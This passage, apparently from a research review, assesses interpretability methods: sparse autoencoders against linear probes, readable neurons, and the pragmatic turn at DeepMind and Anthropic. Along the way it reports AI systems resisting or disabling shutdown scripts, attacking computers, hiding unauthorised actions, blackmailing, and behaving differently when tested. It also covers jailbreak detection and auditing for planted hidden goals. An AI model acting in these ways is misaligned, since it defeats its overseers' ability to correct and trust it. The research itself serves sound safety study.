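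Most of these results made models more capable. Only the steering result directly concerns controlling them, and none of the results required a complete understanding of any network. Potts also counts informal analysis as interpretability, so the list is longer than a stricter definition would allow. The list is good evidence that studying networks is useful, but we can't infer much from it about whether understanding them completely would be more useful.

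If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk today, Potts would rely mainly on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing and little on interpretability. Potts would still invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests will "inevitably" start to fail as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. This hedge makes sense even if interpretability has done little for safety so far. Potts nonetheless advises the interpretability field to diversify away from AI safety.

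### Whether networks have parts people can read

Investing in deep understanding can be worthwhile only if trained networks have a structure that people can understand. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program, where each part has a description that holds in every context.

Neurons looked like poor candidates for such parts. In InceptionV1, an early image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models seemed worse. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote about 307,000 short explanations of neurons in GPT-2, and only 5,203 of them (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. Many researchers concluded that superposition had mixed the concepts together, and turned to SAEs to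 separate them.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly wrong. The paper attributes InceptionV1's tangled appearance to flaws in the model's design, made worse by weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. Changes to the design that helped deep layers learn raised the share to between 99% and 100%, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

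Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts detecting new things related to those it already detects as training proceeds. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final triggers might think they were unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does different things when positive and negative counts as two. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and roughly 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the estimate comes from preliminary audits. The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly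 to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, which a stricter judge could count as separate jobs.

Other work supports the general direction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAE features do. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text is usually unrelated to the neuron's subject. In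 a harder test, the second model used the description to simulate the neuron word by word, which recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored after the neuron was switched off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have multiple unrelated functions.

Cammarata and Tigges both work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so related findings from Anthropic's fellowship programme are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and their output kept roughly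 the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

In an opposing result, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained AlexNet, an image model from 2012, less completely and less clearly than directions that combine many neurons. This may not conflict with Cammarata's account, which attributes much of the trouble to older designs. Together, the late-2026 findings make it considerably more plausible that a language model's basic parts have meanings people can state.

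### From readable neurons to readable behaviour

A dictionary does not explain a novel, and knowing what each neuron does may similarly leave a model's behaviour unexplained. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which sounds encouraging. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If each neuron's role took ten words to describe, the description for a single token would run to

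286,000 × 10 = 2.86 million words

This overstates the difficulty for many questions. The 286,000 neurons preserve nearly all of the model's predictive ability, and explaining one particular choice might require far fewer. The number still shows how hard it is to give a full account of a model, and the difficulty increases as models grow.

The connections between parts are a separate obstacle. Turner and colleagues describe interference weights, which link parts of a network that have no useful relationship. They can arise when many features are connected through a space with too few dimensions to keep them apart. Two features that never occur together in real text may still have a strong connection, and someone reading the network like a program could mistake it for part of the network's logic. So the computation can remain hard to read even after researchers have correctly labelled every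 feature.

Several researchers told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay changed less than its enthusiastic reception suggested. According to Newsroom America's summary, Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. According to testingthewaters, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models whose designs are secret.

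Neural networks may also contain structure that humans cannot understand. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer follow, and calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to a November item in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Krenn thinks tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. If the same approach worked for neural networks, people would understand each piece but would have to trust a tool for the whole.

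### How far the comparison with basic science goes

Besides number theory, Potts's list of once-dismissed fields includes theoretical physics before the atomic bomb, information theory before digital communication, and neural networks. Nobody can reliably rank research by how useful it will eventually be, so dismissing a whole field is rash.

The list shows that some useful fields once looked useless, but a funder needs to know the chance that a field that looks useless now will turn out useful. If these four came from ten dismissed fields, that chance would be 40% and backing such fields would be an excellent policy, but it would be only 0.4% if they came from a thousand. Potts doesn't give the total, which is hard to estimate because most fields that came to nothing have been forgotten.

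Even if nobody could rank fields, it would make sense to fund many of them, which supports giving interpretability some money but not a large share. Interpretability also differs from number theory because it has a stated purpose and a deadline. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for over two thousand years before anyone used them to build public-key encryption, and they lost nothing by waiting. Research can also be useful without making people safer, as the atomic bomb shows.

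### Whether understanding can arrive in time

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models, but his own dates suggest that interpretability would lose. His estimate in April 2025 that interpretability would take five to ten years implies 2030 to 2035, while he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they arrived in 2027, interpretability would be three to eight years late. Amodei proposed using export controls on chips to give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and using part of that lead to work on interpretability, but even two full years would be less than the minimum delay of three.

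Amodei replies that partial progress in the race still helps, because every advance makes some problems easier to diagnose. He also considers interpretability the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that a model is dangerous, which might persuade companies to slow down and give researchers more time. AI progress can also speed up interpretability research. Tigges and colleagues already use agents to run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions, work that once took people a great deal of time. How much this helps depends on whether the agents improve faster than the models they study become more complicated.

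In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. If powerful systems are close, the case for long-term research is strongest when it also produces useful results along the way. Potts's proposed investment would do this by using analyses of activations to strengthen behavioural tests while those tests still work.

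## The case for judging interpretability by the tasks it helps with

In December 2025, a year before Anthropic's team turned away from complete explanations, Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks. They kept the skills and tools they developed for that purpose, but they now choose problems that matter for safety and judge their work by whether it helps solve them. They call this pragmatic interpretability. They accept much of what critics say about the field's record but still think researchers should look inside models.

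### Why the DeepMind team changed course

The team had found progress towards complete explanations disappointing. They credit the field with real discoveries, such as signs that models plan ahead and represent whether they know any facts about a person. But these discoveries came from a very incomplete understanding, and one remaining obstacle to a complete one is self-repair. When researchers switch off part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes it harder to tell what the missing part did. Models also now use outside tools and work through long tasks with many steps, which most existing techniques handle badly.

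Meanwhile, models had become more rewarding to study. Apart from minor cases, nobody had observed evaluation awareness before 2025. Once Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it, researchers could test which methods suppressed it. The best was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

The team thinks networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They are willing to work with the readable part and ignore the tail or limit what it can do. In doing so, they concede a good deal to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who argued that a short explanation leaves out the unusual cases. Their approach has the same problem, because the most dangerous failures may come from the tail. Limits on the tail would help only if researchers can establish them for a large model.

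Work by Cammarata and others on neurons has since cast doubt on one of the obstacles the DeepMind team listed, superposition. The team had already said they could not rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time and money, but they wanted to judge interpretability by what it helps people do rather than by how closely it approximates the network.

### From a safety goal to a test on today's models

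A project starts with an account of how it could help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. From this the team derives a safety goal, which they call a North Star. The goal usually concerns future models, so they then choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it. The post gives several examples:

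| Safety goal | Proxy task |
|---|---|
| Stop models from acting differently when tested | Take a current model that does this and suppress the difference |
| Find hidden goals in powerful future systems | Plant a goal in a model and see whether investigators who don't know it can find it |
| Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies that arise naturally, such as when someone asks a model whether it faked its tests |
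| Control what a model learns from data with a misleading cue that nobody can remove | Train on data in which every example contains the cue, and stop the model from learning it without changing the data |

The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success at it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. They spent the first half of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, which failed this check because better reconstruction did not show whether SAEs were useful for anything.

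The last row of the table describes a real project that the team supervised. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried several ideas that failed before finding one that worked. They identified directions in the activations that represented unwanted concepts and removed those directions during training. The method could prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Casademunt and Juang could tell which ideas were failing because the task stayed much the same throughout.

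### Exploration with a deadline

Some projects start from curiosity instead of a task. The team recommends that these projects use a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, such as a reasoning model or a real case of deception. It holds work on tiny models, or on models with planted flaws, to a higher standard because the results may not carry over. Researchers then explore freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. At the end, they look for an objective test of their findings. If they can't find one, they may extend the deadline once, and after that they should try something else.

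Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the team also supervised, compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders what it has written. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well. They guessed that reasoning training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. At those points, they used a steering vector to make the base model backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

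The team wants tests like this one, whose result matters to people outside interpretability. They would give more weight to finding that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail than to finding an SAE feature that seems to represent evaluation awareness.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic gives tasks a smaller role. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey finds them useful as a final check but not as a guide during research. One of Lindsey's projects began by asking what a model's "Assistant" persona is, and the researchers worked on it for a month or two without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the persona, and could then test whether holding it at a high value would make the model harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project early. The DeepMind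 team attributes this success partly to unusually good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where much remains undiscovered, and doubts that most researchers can count on either.

### The simplest method first

Once researchers have a task, the team advises them to start with the easiest methods that might work, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing, and to develop a new method only when these fail. The team admits that interpretability researchers, including its own members, tend to prefer intellectually satisfying techniques.

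The rule still allows for complicated methods that help enough to justify their complexity, as natural language autoencoders did in the auditing game described earlier. Results for individual neurons are more mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons need no labels or extra training, so they could still be the best choice for a problem too new to have labelled examples.

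The team illustrates the rule mainly with the case described earlier, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled its shutdown script. They wanted to know whether the behaviour was misaligned or had a harmless explanation. White-box methods needed a lot of compute on such a large model, so they read its written reasoning first. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. If so, resolving the conflict should end the behaviour. A clearer prompt did end it, and the team ended the investigation.

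### What the shutdown case proves

This case supports the critics. People often say they need interpretability to learn why a model misbehaved, but here a leading interpretability team found out why by reading text and editing a prompt, and looking inside the model added nothing. The team no longer believes, as it once did, that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

However, nobody tried a white-box method, so the case can't show that one would have failed. The team also relied on Gemini writing down the conflict between the two instructions. If the conflict had affected Gemini's behavior without appearing in what it wrote, the team would have had to guess at the cause.

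It is also less certain that confusion explains the model's behavior than that clarifying the prompt fixes it. A confused model would comply once someone clarified the prompt, but so would a model that preferred to keep running and gave way only to the most emphatic order. An engineer who only needs the model to shut down can ignore the difference, but it matters much more to someone deciding how far to trust the model in situations the prompts don't cover.

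Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt. The DeepMind team speculated that models specialised for programming might seek out anything that looks like a coding puzzle, including a shutdown script, but could not investigate because the models are closed. The explanation for Gemini therefore does not cover all models, and the same behaviour may have different causes in others.

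Defenders of interpretability can still point out that interpretability researchers solved the problem. The team formed a hypothesis, predicted what a change would do and checked the prediction, and defenders believe interpretability research develops these skills. But this supports hiring interpretability researchers more than it supports building interpretability tools.

### Anthropic's new priorities

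Anthropic's interpretability team also shifted towards practical safety work during 2026. In the December update, Lindsey writes that the team now focuses more on research likely to affect that work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team has a much longer horizon of about ten years, although it especially values work that proves useful within two to five.

One reason for the change is that Anthropic has real incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" and which parts of its situation led to the decision. Nanda had described this kind of work a year earlier in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. If a model put a security hole in important monitoring code, it might only have been confused, and people would not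 respond properly without a rigorous account of what had happened and why.

Monitoring is another reason. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, and it still does some basic research on how models think and generalise from training.

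The two teams reached similar strategies despite different views of black-box methods. The DeepMind team was pleasantly surprised by how well these methods worked, while Lindsey worries that they will get worse. Both may be right, since the shutdown case involved a 2025 model and Lindsey is describing models from late 2026. If written reasoning becomes less informative, researchers who start with the simplest method will need white-box tools more often.

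The two leading teams' choice is some evidence for the new approach, because both had invested heavily in the older aim. But neither announcement measures how much more safety the new approach delivers for the same effort.

### A standard for published research

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a similar standard for the whole field. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights inform or guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without those insights.

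They rate work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness measures how precisely the researchers specify an action, from a vague remark that the results "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation measures how good the evidence is that the action helps. They rate both the study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to chess players and Anthropic's use of activations in a safety audit of Claude, for example, as high on both scales. They also want researchers to use realistic models and data, and to show that a method beats prompting and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) without damaging the model's other abilities.

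Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of such work partly on incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing any use for it, and reviewers may dismiss applications as mere engineering. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer marked the paper as not actionable enough. This figure is a weak measure of the whole field, because one reviewer's complaint was enough to count a paper and the authors had chosen a workshop on this theme. A more basic barrier is that most methods need a model's parameters and activations, which companies often keep private for the powerful models that worry people most.

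Applying the standard to each paper on its own could be misleading. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described a transformer's MLP blocks as a kind of memory, in which patterns in the input retrieve stored information. Orgad and colleagues place this study low on both scales because it recommended no specific action, but within a year other researchers were using the idea to edit facts inside models. A funder who had demanded an application in 2021 would have turned the study down. Orgad and colleagues don't ask for every study to have an application, and they consider exploratory work essential.

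Work can also be actionable without making anyone safer. Better performance counts as a goal outside interpretability, so a method that helps a robot learn from less data would be actionable. The DeepMind team starts from a safety goal because they think practical tasks help researchers find true insights, but not necessarily important ones.

### How a proxy task can mislead

Researchers who try to improve a benchmark score can succeed without improving the ability it is meant to measure. The DeepMind post gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly admits to lying. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies and the model admits to 95 of them, so the detector scores 95%. If a later model admits to only 5 lies in every 100, the detector will catch only 5% of them, even though its score on the old benchmark is still 95%.

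The team's answer is to keep trying to disprove their own results, test them on different data, and replace a proxy task when it no longer tracks the goal. This works only if researchers notice that the two have diverged, which is hard when the goal concerns models that don't exist yet. In the Sonnet 4.5 work, for example, several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring out the blackmail that other vectors did. A score based only on what the model said about tests would not have distinguished the two groups.

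The team's reply to people who worry that narrow tasks will crowd out understanding is that a task can test understanding directly, as an auditing game does. In the original game, however, the investigators had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later showed that investigators with NLAs could sometimes succeed without the training data, and removing it makes the task a better test of whether people can read a model's internals.

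### Whether the new approach gives up too much

Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable", and blamed a culture of deference in the field, especially towards Olah. Hendrycks had deliberately left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. So far, the doubts about complete reverse-engineering have held up well. But the DeepMind team says it could not have confidently judged SAEs without testing them on tasks, and the same tests showed SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses. The two sides are closer in practice than this exchange suggests, since Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend methods much like the steering vectors the team now favours.

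In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Ngo objected from the opposite direction, arguing that researchers who ask how their work will have an impact within ten years are less likely to make important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

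The post had anticipated this objection, and its authors think it "might be true". They agree that some undirected research should continue but disagree about how much the field needs. They expect curiosity-driven work to attract more researchers than its results justify, because people enjoy it, so they want the next researcher to be more pragmatic. They don't count how many researchers work on each approach, and they find it hard to tell whether too many work on complete reverse-engineering. Another commenter pointed out to Ngo that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

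Ngo also wrote that "everyone sure seems to have given up" on solving the alignment problem, but later clarified that this was mostly about other work, such as alarming demonstrations and policy proposals, which aims more to persuade politicians than to make models safer. Ngo considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than that but feared it could drift the same way. For example, research on evaluation awareness might help engineers fix a model, or might only produce better evidence for convincing politicians and company leaders. The team agrees that it has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but it feels more optimistic about making AGI go well, which was always its purpose.

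The team credits Shah with having reached many of its conclusions years earlier. Shah replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from partial improvements. Shah thinks that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can know in advance that they will be enough. Ngo agrees that they might reduce the risk, but thinks this depends on luck and wants more research that could show beforehand that a solution will work.

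## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the clearest test so far of the critics' claim that simpler methods do the same jobs better. The field invested heavily in SAEs, and interpretability researchers then ran the comparisons themselves. Barez and colleagues note that SAEs grew out of decades of work on sparse coding. By 2024, researchers had trained them on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and many hoped the resulting features would be the concepts the models use.

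### What the training rewards

An SAE receives an activation *x* and computes a strength *z*, zero or positive, for each of *m* features. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1, and *b* is a constant offset. In the standard version, training minimises the average over many activations of

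*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The term ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero so that each activation uses only a few features. The number *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest few features.

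This objective does not measure whether a feature is useful. Suppose a model represents a poodle by adding a "dog" direction and a "poodle" direction, each with strength 1 and at right angles to the other. An SAE that uses both features incurs a penalty of 2*λ*. One merged feature pointing halfway between them, with strength √2, would reconstruct the activation equally well with a penalty of only about 1.41*λ*, so training favours the merged feature. The "dog" feature then does not activate on poodles, a failure researchers call feature absorption, and anyone who uses that feature to detect dogs will miss poodles.

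Better reconstruction can come with worse features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that larger SAEs consistently reconstruct activations better, but their performance on practical tasks often levels off or falls.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. The SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. They recovered the most common features and missed the rare ones, which is a problem for safety work because the concepts that matter may seldom occur.

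They also trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. These partly random SAEs did almost as well on standard tests. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, on how well a language model could describe their features. On making precise edits, such as getting the model to answer that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

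Training could still change the "close to random" directions a fair amount, because the rule allowed up to 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. So training has some effect, but the usual tests barely detect much of it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

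### DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a task defined without reference to interpretability. The task was to detect from a model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful, even when the request used a jailbreak.

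For training, they used harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data. This out-of-distribution set mattered most, since real attackers also use jailbreaks that a training set doesn't include.

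The team expected SAEs to do well on it. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should learn fewer of these patterns and so cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

The linear probe instead did better than the SAE probes. It scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit it and handled new prompts of familiar kinds, but they did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

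This is partly because the SAEs lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its out-of-distribution score dropped by 0.048. That probe would rank about 1 in 20 pairs of prompts in the wrong order, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the original probe. The team could not say whether better SAEs would fix this. "Harmful intent" might be a mixture of many concepts that no small set of features captures, or the SAEs might have learned the right concepts badly.

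The comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed. While inspecting SAE features early on, the team noticed that one of the best at separating the two datasets responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from a cleaner dataset that SAEs had helped to produce.

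Smith and colleagues then cut back their basic research on SAEs and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They based this partly on work by other groups, who had found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and for steering them. The few successes against proper baselines mostly came from narrow settings.

### A wider test on 113 datasets

One task might simply suit SAEs badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They tested probes under ordinary conditions and under four harder ones:

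- very few training examples
- far more examples of one answer than the other
- wrong labels on some of the training data
- test examples of a different kind from the training examples

In most of these conditions, they measured something close to the gain defined at the start of this report. They imagined an engineer who picks whichever of five standard methods does best on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final results.

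SAE probes did not improve the engineer's results. Under ordinary conditions, the engineer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Performance did not meaningfully improve with scarce or unbalanced data either. Validation data would mislead the engineer when labels were wrong or test examples were changed, so those tests compared an SAE probe directly with a standard one. The SAE probe did no better overall.

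A feature's label can be misleading. A feature labeled "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because it responded only to the English phrase and not at all to the French one.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make a method look more successful than it is. SAE probes that used only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. That win rate rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used every token while the baselines still used only the last. When the baselines also used every token, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

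The study used two mid-sized open models, and its authors call it a single data point on SAEs. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they accept that someone with a promising idea for better SAEs might reasonably pursue it, but say this is different from believing that current SAEs are great.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that in all these tests, someone names a concept in advance, such as harmful intent, and the method has to detect it or act on it. An SAE starts at a disadvantage because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, while a linear probe learns directly from labelled examples. But nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. An SAE produces thousands of candidate concepts without labels, and people can then look for the ones that matter.

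An SAE feature can also help with discovery even if it makes too many errors to be a good detector. Suppose 1,000 documents share some odd property and a feature responds to only 400 of them. The feature would miss 60% of the cases as a detector, but 400 examples are plenty for a researcher to notice the pattern. The researcher can then have a language model check every document for it, without the feature.

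There is good evidence that this works on large collections of text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to suggest what makes people click on headlines, what distinguishes Republican from Democratic speeches, and what predicts a restaurant's rating. Of 60 suggestions, 45 were statistically significant on new data, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. One was that headlines mentioning surprise attract more clicks. The SAE method also used less than a tenth of the compute of recent methods that rely on language models throughout.

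Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to the behaviour of AI models. They hid 10 texts with unusual combinations of traits, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations, while a language model given the same texts did so only in some orderings. They also found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models, and that maths prompts in a particular format make the open model Tulu 3 add "I hope it is correct", a pattern it learned from its training data.

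The behavior found in Tulu is harmless, but developers would want to know about a dangerous one with a similar trigger. Peng and colleagues describe a case more relevant to safety, in which researchers used SAEs to examine the human ratings that developers use to train assistants. The researchers found that raters often preferred toxic answers, so a model trained on those ratings could learn to produce them.

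Most of these discoveries came from analyzing text, not the internals of the model being studied. Jiang and colleagues passed every model's answers through a separate Llama model and read the features there, so they didn't need access to Grok-4's internals. This makes the method practical for outsiders, but its success is weak evidence that SAEs reveal how a model works. Peng and colleagues describe some evidence that they do. Researchers studying how a model adds 36 and 59 found one feature for the final digit 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 and 50, which together produce 95.

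The advantage of SAEs over simpler methods is also less certain for discovery than the headline figures suggest. Jiang and colleagues report costs two to eight times lower than those of a language model, but they count only the text processed and leave out the training of the SAE, which they took ready-made. Kantamneni and colleagues twice used an SAE to find a problem in a dataset, and worked out only afterwards that they could have found it without one. In a well-known grammar dataset, an SAE feature led them to many wrong labels, and an ordinary probe then pointed to the same errors. In a dataset of human and AI writing, the problem was that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

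### Whether newer results change the verdict

By late 2026, the alternatives to SAEs included the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse as SAE features. If so, one of the main reasons for training an SAE disappears. Interest has shifted toward neurons. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced in November that the site, where researchers browse labelled features, had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

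*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) found more mixed results in a model trained on health records. It compared an SAE with the simple method of keeping only the large individual numbers in an activation. The simple method's features corresponded better to explicit rules, with a median score of 0.751 against 0.699 for the SAE. But the method lost about 81% of the variation in the activations, while the SAE lost 0.2%. The simple method might be preferable for finding a few clear features, but accounting for everything the model represents would require the SAE.

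Other 2026 work is more favourable to SAEs. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a paper that replies to the earlier negative results on steering and argues that SAEs can beat simple baselines at that task. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) still call SAEs a valuable tool and present a new version. None of this overturns the results on detection. A developer who can collect labelled examples of a known danger should start with a linear probe, and SAEs are worth trying when nobody knows what to look for.

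### From one technique to the field

How much the result counts against interpretability as a whole depends on which method won. Sam Marks, who helped create an auditing game, argued in a comment on the DeepMind post that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the linear probe. The experiment tested whether a detector generalises better when it uses only a few understandable concepts. If it doesn't, interpretability in general is limited for this task, and better SAEs would not change that.

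Marks also says that a linear probe doesn't count as interpretability when someone uses it only as a classifier and never examines the direction it found. On that view, the probe's success was a success for ordinary machine learning. But the probe used the model's activations, so the result doesn't support relying on black-box methods alone. Neither study was designed to compare probes with a good text filter, which is the comparison a company would need when deciding how to monitor its chatbot.

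One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap on that task counts against SAEs whatever the explanation. The researcher also found it worrying that convincing uses were so hard to find for a method that was supposed to be a major advance. Marks had never expected SAEs to explain a model completely and exactly, and agreed that people who had expected this should change their minds.

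Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in correcting a model when no available data separates the wanted behaviour from the unwanted one. In earlier work, Marks and co-authors used SAE features to remove the influence of gender from a classifier of people's biographies, without labelled examples that isolated gender. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the demonstration less impressive, but still thinks the approach could help where no list of words captures the problem.

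The doubts also extend to circuit tracing, which often relies on close relatives of SAEs. Smith and colleagues did not expect those methods to transform the field either, though Korznikov and colleagues have not run their random baselines on them.

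## Does changing a model's internals control it better than prompting or training?

Researchers read a model's internals to detect dangers, and they also change them to make the model behave differently, for example more honestly. Developers can already change behaviour by telling the model what they want (prompting) or by training it further (fine-tuning), so a new method has to improve on those.

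### How a steering vector works

Suppose researchers want to make a model less sycophantic. They record its activations at one layer for flattering answers and for frank ones, and subtract one average from the other, as described earlier:

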